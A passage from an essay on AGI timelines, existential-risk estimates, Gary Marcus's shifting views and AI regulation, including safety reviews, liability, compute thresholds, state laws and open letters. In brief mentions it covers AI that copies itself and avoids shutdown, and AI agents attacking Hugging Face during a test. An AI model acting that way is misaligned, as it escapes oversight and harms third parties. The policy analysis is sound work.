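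Timelines still mattered in another way, because the skeptics did not expect AI to become more powerful than humanity until 2450. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, that machines would take longer to master physical work than mental work, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. One said he would view the risk substantially differently for the 22nd century or later. A forecast of when AI can do most jobs is therefore different from a forecast of when it could take over, and most of the skeptics' optimism about this century seems to have depended on the takeover forecast.

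The last two rows of the table count any of several severe outcomes: extinction, the death of half the population, or a large and lasting fall in how people rate their lives. Including the outcomes short of extinction raises the skeptics' estimate for this century to 7.6%, and extending the period to a thousand years brings the two groups' estimates within ten percentage points of each other. The skeptics even gave a slightly higher probability than the other group, 4% against 2%, that misuse of AI would badly reduce human well-being by 2100. Because the figures combine several outcomes, we can't tell from them whether the groups would also converge on extinction alone over a thousand years.

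Rosenberg and colleagues did not calculate how much of the gap came from timelines, but they estimated that events before 2030 would narrow it very little. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The skeptics gave such a finding a 1% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

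Much of the remaining disagreement was about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. For each side, one of the most informative things that could happen by 2030 was for people it already trusted to change their minds.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. It also predates every model released since spring 2023. It is good evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments about existential risk, spend weeks discussing them and still disagree. It also suggests that they may not have to agree before supporting some precautions. One skeptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

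### Catastrophe without AGI

So far, the calculations have counted only catastrophes that AGI causes. Weaker systems could cause them too, so the full risk is

(chance of AGI × risk if it arrives) + (chance of no AGI × risk if it doesn't)

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe from weaker AI is 1% in a decade without AGI. For the person with a short timeline, who gives AGI a 60% chance, including this risk raises the total only from 6% to 6.4%. For the skeptic, who has a long timeline, it nearly doubles the total, from 1% to 1.9%. The 1% is made up, and the actual risk could be close to zero if weaker systems can cause only disasters from which people recover.

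Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the familiar harms of AI (manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs) could accumulate into an existential catastrophe. They could wear down the institutions people depend on, including markets, democratic government and trust between citizens, until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. She contrasts this accumulative path with a decisive one, in which a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe.

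Whether such harms accumulate depends on how well societies repair the damage between them. Imagine five shocks, the first of which has a 1% chance of causing a collapse. If society recovers completely each time, the risk from all five is about 5%. If each shock leaves it twice as fragile as before, the risks are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and the total is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84) ≈ 28%

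Kasirzadeh uses this idea to connect two groups that usually don't engage with each other's arguments. Hinton has distinguished his fears about existential risk from Timnit Gebru's concerns about bias and other present harms, which he did not consider existentially serious. If harms accumulate, Gebru's concerns could be an early stage of what Hinton fears, and a long timeline for AGI would be little comfort because the damage has already begun.

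The hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would recognize the threshold beyond which a society can't recover. Studies of the 2024 elections found little measurable damage from AI, although trust can decline without changing who wins. Societies also learn from shocks, as banks do when they tighten security after a fraud. An existential catastrophe requires that society never recover, but people have rebuilt even after wars and plagues that destroyed states and killed large parts of whole populations. The accumulative argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophe than for existential catastrophe.

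Giving a weak system too much power, which Marcus warned about in 2023, would be a faster route. It is the easiest route for an AGI skeptic to accept, because the danger comes from the system's mistakes. An AI with no goals of its own could start a war by misreading a radar signal as an attack, if an officer or a computer acted on its advice. Such a war would be a catastrophe, but it might leave billions of people alive.

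### Marcus's estimates of extinction

Marcus has never thought AGI would be harmless. The Good Fight's *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (2023), a podcast from the week of his Senate testimony, describes him as believing that the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence, but that superior AI might pose a serious threat to humanity when it eventually arrived.

Marcus was less worried about extinction in the near term. The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), based on a June 2023 interview with the news agency AFP, reported his view that existential threats "may currently be 'overblown.'" He limited this claim to the present. In the longer version printed by the Taipei Times, he said he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now," because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He worried more about poor control over AI, which he thought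 posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential" ones.

As an example of a catastrophe, he said somebody might use AI to manipulate the markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate to nuclear war. About extinction, he said, "I don't know." He had just declined to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Altman had signed, and he asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on the technology at all.

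In May 2025, Gary Marcus debated AI's existential risk with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira (2025), in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, described the disagreement as whether p(doom) was about 50% or less than 1%. Marcus later said he had argued that people were too resourceful, too genetically diverse and too widely spread for AI to kill them all. He thought catastrophe was likely but extinction was "vanishingly unlikely."

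Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%," for reasons that had little to do with AI becoming more intelligent. He had concluded that serious damage to the planet would require an extraordinarily powerful and reckless person, with influence over governments and the public, to give a great deal of power to AI that he could not properly control. He thought Musk fitted the description.

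The immediate cause was the launch of Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, on 9 July 2025. At the launch, Musk said AI would probably be good for humanity, but if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text at the time, and xAI had trouble stopping it. Musk's plans for billions of robots and a report that the Defense Department had begun using Grok also alarmed Marcus. He feared that LLMs might one day control drones or even nuclear weapons.

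None of this required AGI. Marcus wrote that Grok was a long way from it and was hardly smart enough to plan world domination. He also gave reasons not to panic. He thought Musk had almost no chance of getting a billion robots that decade and was losing political influence, and he pointed out that other companies' models mostly did not behave like Grok. He said his estimate of the risk was still lower than those of most people in the industry.

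By Carlsmith's rule, someone whose estimate was 1% in May should have thought there was at most a one-in-three chance that it would ever reach 3%, and someone at 0.1% at most a one-in-30 chance. A change that large should follow a real surprise. Musk's remark may have been one, but the rest of the news was close to what Marcus had predicted, since he had been warning for two years that reckless companies were giving power to AI they couldn't control. He was either too confident in May or overreacted in July.

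Marcus also leaves it unclear what the 3% measures. The essay opens with the chance that humans will "literally go extinct," but it ends with the danger of somebody releasing an AI that causes "significant harm to the world," the phrase Altman had used at the Senate hearing. If Marcus meant significant harm, 3% is strangely low for someone who had considered catastrophe likely two months earlier. If he meant extinction, he did not explain how one man's robots would reach everyone, though in May he had been reassured by how scattered and resourceful people are.

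## Which rules make sense when the arrival of AGI is uncertain

Lawmakers have to vote on AI rules without knowing when AGI will arrive, but they can ask what a proposed rule would do if AGI came within five years and what it would do if AGI came after 2045. Marcus's proposals are a useful place to start because he made them for AI that he thought was far from AGI.

### How Marcus's scheme would work

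In his written answers to senators in June 2023, Marcus said scrutiny should increase with the number of users. A small release for research might need only registration. Before a large-scale release, a company would have to submit a safety case to outside experts, who could demand more data or further safeguards. Auditors would check the product after release for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and a national agency would watch for new risks and gaps in the law. At the hearing, he had also said the agency should be able to recall products.

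He admitted he was no expert on organizing such an agency, but suggested starting from the FDA's organization chart, with directors for different kinds of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different dangers, such as cybercrime and market manipulation.

Marcus wanted companies to be liable for some indirect harm, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots. He also wanted licenses and watermarks for tracing harm. But criminals can often remove a watermark from text by rewording the text, so watermarks would mostly identify people who weren't trying to avoid detection.

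Companies would also have to tell government inspectors whether a given work was in their training data, and pay for the inspections. Marcus proposed this to protect artists, but disclosure matters for safety too. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he explains that an accuracy test is less informative if the model was already trained on the material. Reviewers who don't know what was in the training data can't tell whether a model has learned to solve a problem or has memorized the answer.

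He was vaguest about the international body. He wanted countries to work toward a global agency and supported two very different models for it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, does research, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. An AI safety laboratory modeled on CERN would need money and scientists, but an inspectorate would need governments to let foreigners inspect their data centers, which is much harder to arrange.

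### Reviewing one chatbot

Suppose that a company wants to release a general-purpose chatbot to 100 million people. Marcus gave only an outline of the review, but it could work like this:

1. The company registers the chatbot and tries it on a small group.
2. It submits a safety case. This describes the product and its expected users, summarizes the training data, reports the company's own tests and known failures, and explains how the safeguards work.
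3. Outside experts repeat some of the tests, run others that the company has not seen, and ask for whatever is missing.
4. The agency refuses the release, approves it, or approves part of it, perhaps for adults only or for the first million users.
5. After release, the company reports serious incidents and auditors look for others. The agency can restrict or recall the product.

For each serious harm, the safety case would have to estimate how often it happens and how bad it is, and then show that the benefits are greater. Estimating how often is harder than it sounds. If testers run *n* independent conversations without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean conversations:

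3 / 10,000 × 100 million conversations a day = up to 30,000 serious failures a day

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. No panel of experts could read that many, but a million users having one conversation a day would produce that many in three days. This is a good reason to release a chatbot in stages, as Marcus suggested. A staged release works only if somebody notices the failures and the first users resemble the later ones. A trial with adults would show little about how the chatbot responds to a 13-year-old.

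The agency's power to recall a product also depends on how it was released. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Reviewers would therefore need stronger evidence before approving an open release, which could stop small developers and researchers from sharing models that would have done no harm.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

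A trial can measure whether a drug works because the drug treats a particular condition, but a chatbot may write code for one user and give another advice about a divorce. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of large technology companies, pointed out that nobody agrees on what counts as efficacy in AI. Marcus's comparison of benefits and risks needs evidence of efficacy. AI Now saw the lack of such evidence as a reason to regulate, because a company that can't sell its product without evidence will collect some.

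Companies also change their chatbots all the time, whereas the contents of a pill stay the same. The FDA faces this problem in its own field, and Digital Health Insights reports that the agency asked for public comment by 19 October 2026 on how to handle generative AI tools whose future changes nobody can fully specify during testing. An AI agency could require a new review only after a substantial change, but it would have to define "substantial," and even a small change to a chatbot's instructions can alter its behavior.

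Drug trials mostly measure harm to the people who take the drug. A similar trial of a chatbot would not have included Turley, the law professor it falsely accused, or the criminals who search a released product for weaknesses. A review before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test.

These differences make monitoring after release more important for AI than for drugs, but the FDA's own monitoring is weak. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 government report in which the FDA recognized that its methods for monitoring products on the market were "inadequate." Reports of harm were late, incomplete, or missing.

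Opponents of drug-style approval for AI think the delay would do more harm than the products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years more to approve it for some of its main uses. The essay cites estimates that such delays caused thousands of deaths a year. A slow review of a very good medical AI could do similar harm. This supports deadlines and limited early releases, but it is a weaker argument against reviewing a chatbot whose benefits nobody has measured.

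Hassabis proposed a faster kind of review in July 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), AI companies would fund a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices Wall Street under government supervision. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models about 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the tests could become mandatory once they proved effective.

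In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus wrote that he was "genuinely excited," though he still wanted testing that was ideally mandatory, transparent and independent. The two reviews would look for different things. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but a model that passed those tests could still give dangerous advice to a teenager.

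### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that affects all of these proposals. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

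Social media is the usual example of acting too late. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 but did not have to testify before Congress until 2018 (interview, University at Buffalo, 2025). By then technology companies were rich enough to influence the rules Congress was considering.

Regulators can also act on the wrong fear. *AI Regulation* describes an earlier debate about synthetic DNA, in which some people wanted to restrict access to scientific knowledge because amateurs might build biological weapons, while others warned against overregulating the field. One article predicted a virus targeting the president's DNA. Nobody is known to have made one, but that doesn't prove the broader worry about biological weapons was foolish.

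Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct and looking for mistakes early. A good early rule for AI would therefore produce information and be easy to change. Incident reporting produces information, and a law can be easy to change if it expires unless legislators renew it, or if an agency can revise its technical details.

His advice has less force if AGI is close and might cause an existential catastrophe, because nobody could correct that mistake afterward. A government that believed this would have reason to accept some expensive or hard-to-reverse rules.

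### The same rules on two timelines

The last column gives judgements about usefulness, but a badly written version of any of these rules could still do more harm than good.

| Instrument | Reason for it | If AGI arrives within five years | If AGI arrives after 2045 | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Present harm and future capability | Gives warning of control failures, if an agency can act quickly | Provides decades of evidence about what goes wrong | On both timelines |
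| Audits | Present harm and future capability | Show whether companies follow their own safety plans | Give auditors time to develop good standards | On both timelines |
| Pre-release review | Mostly present harm for Marcus; future capability for Hassabis | Catches some dangerous models, but misses those used only inside a company | Prevents harm from widely used products, at the cost of some delay | On both timelines, if it is quick and small releases are exempt |
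| Liability | Mostly present harm | Courts may not finish a case in time | Judges and insurers gradually make carelessness expensive | On both, but more useful on the long one |
| Use-specific rules | Present harm | Protect people now, but may miss agents with no fixed use | Prevent much of the ordinary harm | On both timelines |
| Compute-based licensing | Future capability | Covers the few companies most likely to build AGI | The threshold will probably be out of date | Mainly on the short timeline |
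| Training pause | Future capability | May give researchers time to learn control | Delays useful AI long before the danger arrives | Mainly on the short timeline |

Incident reporting is the easiest of these rules to defend. It would give regulators some of the evidence about harm that they now lack, and it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a product. But regulators would also need to know how many people use a product, and how much, to calculate how often it fails.

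Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage:

expected damage to everyone: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected loss to the company: 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

The company has a financial reason to spend up to $500 million on removing the risk, but removing it would be worth $10 billion to society. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap if an insurer were willing to sell it. For a disaster of this size, a government needs rules that apply before the damage occurs.

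Compute-based licensing does apply beforehand, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training starts. A common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one). A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just reach the threshold:

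6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>26</sup>

But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, after four years a developer could match that model with about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below the threshold. The problem is worse if, as Marcus believes, AGI requires a new design rather than a larger LLM, because the first AGI might then use less computation than the models that need a license. An agency that could change the threshold, or add one based on tests of ability, would reduce this risk.

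A pause raises the same problem of what should trigger it. A bill by Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until the government had a review process running. The pause would begin regardless of how far away AGI was. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The wording by Aguirre that Marcus endorsed would instead stop developers from building more capable and autonomous systems until they could show that they controlled them. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) says that Hassabis's standards body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Such rules depend less on a forecast, because they would restrict few new systems if capabilities stalled and would take effect without a new law if AI advanced quickly. But they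 require tests that can detect the danger, so a government that wants this option should start funding those tests now.

### Capture and the cost to small developers

In *Two Models of AI Oversight*, a June 2023 essay, Marcus returned to his warning about regulatory capture. He had sat near Altman at the hearing and thought him at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but didn't think this mattered much, because Microsoft could reportedly use OpenAI's models as it pleased. He proposed giving independent scientists, ethicists and civil society a say in the rules.

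Regulatory capture can make rules too expensive for small companies or too weak for large ones. A $5 million review costs 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and half for one that earns $10 million. Exempting small companies solves the cost problem but doesn't strengthen weak rules.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found signs of weakness in OpenAI's proposed framework, which specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all support outside testing before release. Their agreement makes a law more likely, but it is also a reason to check who would write the tests.

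Marcus has himself criticized mandatory approval. In *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) argued that the version under discussion in May 2026 would protect the four or five companies able to afford it. They added that most harm arises when people deploy a model, that open models would fall outside the rule, and that no federal agency could yet do the evaluations. They would have accepted a narrower review of abilities related to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

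This criticism applies only partly to Marcus's 2023 proposal, because large-scale deployment would trigger the review he proposed. The objections about open models and missing expertise apply to it just as much. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, Marcus said the essay was meant more to offer a framework than to favor any one bill.

The Cato Institute (2026) fears a different abuse, in which the government uses approval to punish companies it dislikes. The risk is real, especially for products that produce speech. But Axios reports that officials had already improvised restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI twice that summer. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might leave officials less room for favoritism than they have without one.

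### Is existing law enough?

Sonnenfeld and colleagues suggest replacing "AI" in a bill with "software" and asking whether existing law would already address the harm. If it would, they prefer official guidance to a new law. For example, existing law already bars employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

The test helps avoid duplicate laws, but it is hard to apply. According to the essay, bills on automated hiring often duplicate civil rights law, yet it lists discriminatory automated hiring among the harms that clearly justify new rules. A law can also forbid a harm without helping anyone discover it. Hacking was illegal long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but laws against it didn't give regulators advance notice of what the agents could do.

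Hartzog (2023) warned the Senate about "AI half-measures," which only partly protect people while creating the impression that lawmakers have done enough. Disclosure rules are open to this criticism if nobody has the power or staff to act on what companies disclose.

### What the law requires now

| Measure | Main requirements | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documents and a summary of training data; risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models | Both |
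| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Future capability |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, regular risk assessments | Future capability |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits of compliance | Future capability |
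| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Mostly future capability |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the recall power that Marcus wanted. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission to approve each model before release.

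New York's fines are much smaller than the EU's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a later violation.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a basic report on it and report critical incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register and publish a safety framework. They must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which a review before public release would miss.

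New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Harm that a chatbot caused to hundreds of people in separate incidents would not qualify. New York addresses that kind of harm in separate chatbot laws, including one the governor signed in October 2026 that restricts manipulative responses to minors and takes effect in June 2027. California has had a law on companion chatbots since January 2026, and another that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

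The states have thus put Altman's and Marcus's reasons for regulation into different statutes. A bill that failed in Utah would have combined them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

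New York has yet to show that it can enforce its law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the new oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September, about three months before the law takes effect. The state has since opened a registration portal, and on 17 November its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) says the governor is considering emergency shutdown switches.

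The White House accord has no comparable enforcement. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September, and none of its commitments is legally binding.

Congress could still change the states' rules. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also uses the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill, according to a summary released on 19 November, would let states keep laws that are more protective. The full text of the revised bill had not been published by the end of the month.

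## Alliances between AGI skeptics and safety advocates

Passing an AI law requires votes from legislators who disagree about how close AGI is, and campaigners for such laws disagree too. Since 2023, AGI skeptics and safety advocates have sometimes backed the same measure and sometimes refused to, and they have often accused each other of helping AI companies.

### The pause letter

Marcus signed the pause letter with reservations. On the day it came out, he wrote that he had not helped draft it, and he wondered how anyone would know whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design. In a later essay, he admitted that he had signed despite disliking the letter's hype about imminent AGI. A month before the letter, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, had proposed a temporary ban on large-scale deployment that would have allowed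 research to continue. He still preferred that idea, but by the time he saw the letter, its text was final and about 30 prominent people had signed.

Marcus didn't think a moratorium had a realistic chance, but he signed the open letter because he wanted people to speak up together. According to Marketplace, his own concern was misinformation. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that the real news was how many people who were not natural allies had signed, including himself and Yoshua Bengio, his opponent in a heated 2019 debate.

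Some people with concerns much like Marcus's refused to sign the letter. Murray quotes a specialist in language models who thought it paid too little attention to concrete dangers. He said the real danger was that the models were "misleadingly intelligent," good enough for people to deploy them at scale but less reliable than they seemed. Marcus makes the same argument, but he signed the letter.

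Marcus was more annoyed by the DAIR authors. He called their cause legitimate and important, but complained that they wanted it to be "the focus" of AI policy rather than "a focus." He thought that they had missed a chance to oppose a more powerful version of systems they had criticized for years, and that opponents of regulation were probably enjoying the quarrel.

His complaint is fair if signing a letter means supporting its demands but not necessarily its language. Marcus saw the talk of AGI as a flaw in a useful letter. DAIR thought such talk was itself harmful, so it could not sign without adding to a problem it was trying to solve. It also opposed the pause.

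Other critics thought the letter was too weak. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, wanted to stop all AI scaling until researchers had solved alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recalled that he had declined to sign the letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but had been happy that it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to be happy, writing that for years people had used the letter "as a club" against anyone who worried about advanced AI, including many who had never wanted a pause.

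Two months after the pause letter, Mowshowitz signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but Marcus declined. The pause letter had proposed a measure that Marcus could support for his own reasons. The extinction statement proposed no particular measure, and signing it meant agreeing that extinction was at stake, which Marcus doubted.

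One of Marcus's readers suggested that people who wanted the six-month pause for other reasons should write their own petitions for it. It was too late for that, but the following year's campaign for a California bill worked in much the same way.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties, large cyberattacks and similar disasters. Its sponsors eventually listed among its supporters more than 70 academics, over 120 employees of leading AI companies, several unions, some 180 artists and the National Organization for Women. An actor worried about deepfakes could support the bill without sharing Geoffrey Hinton's fear of superintelligence. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) backed the bill because they feared severe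 risks from the next generation of AI. They called it "the bare minimum" and stressed that it had no licensing regime.

Marcus publicly defended the bill against criticism from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who had written in Fortune that it would punish developers for misuse they could not predict and would hurt open-source AI. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of critical harms, and that many of its duties applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. As he understood it, the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down open models that had left their control. He also complained that Li said she favored AI governance but offered no concrete alternative.

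That August, legislators weakened the bill. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus regretted that the state's attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. The bill also no longer created an agency to monitor compliance or required companies to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury. Anthropic had requested some of these changes, and afterward it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

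Marcus still wanted the bill to pass. He hoped the threat of liability would make companies more careful, valued the bill's whistleblower protections, and feared its defeat would convince people that large technology companies always win. But he thought the bill was too narrow, because it mainly addressed disasters causing more than $500 million in damage, and he worried that legislators would pass it and then consider AI "taken care of." He also wanted a federal law, because a patchwork of state laws really could stifle AI development.

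A reader who shared his low opinion of LLMs came to the opposite conclusion, arguing that California would be endorsing the industry's hype by treating these models as potential causes of catastrophe. But The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that none of the major AI companies supported the bill, even though their leaders had repeatedly talked about the need for regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security." Marcus had feared something similar, but he wanted California to pass the bill and then others. His criticism was also useful to people who wanted no bill, which is a risk for anyone who supports a law while pointing out its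 faults.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak testified against the idea for the AI Now Institute, which distrusts predictions of AGI. Amodei, who thought AI might fundamentally change the world within two years, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. Other opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist.

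On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Support for regulating AI was weaker than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Many opponents wanted to preserve the states' power to legislate, or particular laws protecting children or musicians. Marcus objected to a patchwork of state laws, but this was not a reason to support the moratorium, because he wanted a federal law in their place and the moratorium didn't include one.

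Opponents of a proposal don't have to agree on an alternative, so they can form a much broader alliance than its supporters can. This alliance did not go on to win a federal AI law. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

### A ban on superintelligence "for now"

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter text, which its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives in full. The institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The dangers in the preamble range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons.

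Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the open letter, as did Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The letter had 32,214 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and the Future of Life Institute has since reported 134,015.

Marcus isn't among the ten people listed first, but that doesn't show he refused to sign. The statement is close to Aguirre's wording, which Marcus endorsed in September 2026. It also avoids his main objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, because the statement's ban would be neither permanent nor limited to the United States.

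The absence of the companies' leaders is easier to interpret. Max Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies and none had signed. He divided safety advocates into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence safely and before anyone else, and those who want nobody to race toward it.

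Some safety advocates rejected that division. Even people who expect superintelligence and fear it can disagree about banning it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* favored global coordination but also wanted to prepare for a world without it, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Another said he disagreed with the statement and would not sign it, but encouraged any OpenAI employee who agreed with it to sign.

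Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently left the White House, thought the statement was counterproductive. He didn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe, and he feared that enforcing it worldwide would require an organization with far too much power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called it a "Stop AI" letter.

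Mowshowitz found this odd, because Krishnan had also said that he did not expect AGI any time soon. If the statement's critics were right about that, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI companies for years, since it would apply only to superintelligence, which nobody could build yet. This is a good argument for AGI skeptics to consider. But to stop a dangerous project before it succeeded, regulators would have to restrict some systems that are not yet superintelligent, and Ball was right to ask which systems those would be.

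The institute also commissioned a poll in which, according to Fortune (2025), 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that figure, because some of the 95% may have been undecided or wanted milder rules.

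### The companies' employees ask for brakes

"Pacing the Frontier," published on 28 July 2026, was a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, so outsiders like Marcus had no part in it. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

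The statement asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to have the option. Six weeks later Marcus, an AGI skeptic, called for an actual pause, which was more than many of the people building the technology were asking for.

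The administration's response to calls for restraint was discouraging. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The employees had asked for an international effort partly to address this problem, since tools for verifying a slowdown would let each country check on the other.

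The same administration was willing to delay particular products, so officials evidently objected less to slowing one company's release than to slowing the whole country's AI development. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay and restrict the release of another model.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave a different reason for caution about the companies' appeals. In a post that Axios quoted, he said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The signatories were individual employees, who may well disagree with their companies' lobbyists. Still, people can judge whether a company is a reliable ally by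 what it does when a specific bill comes up.

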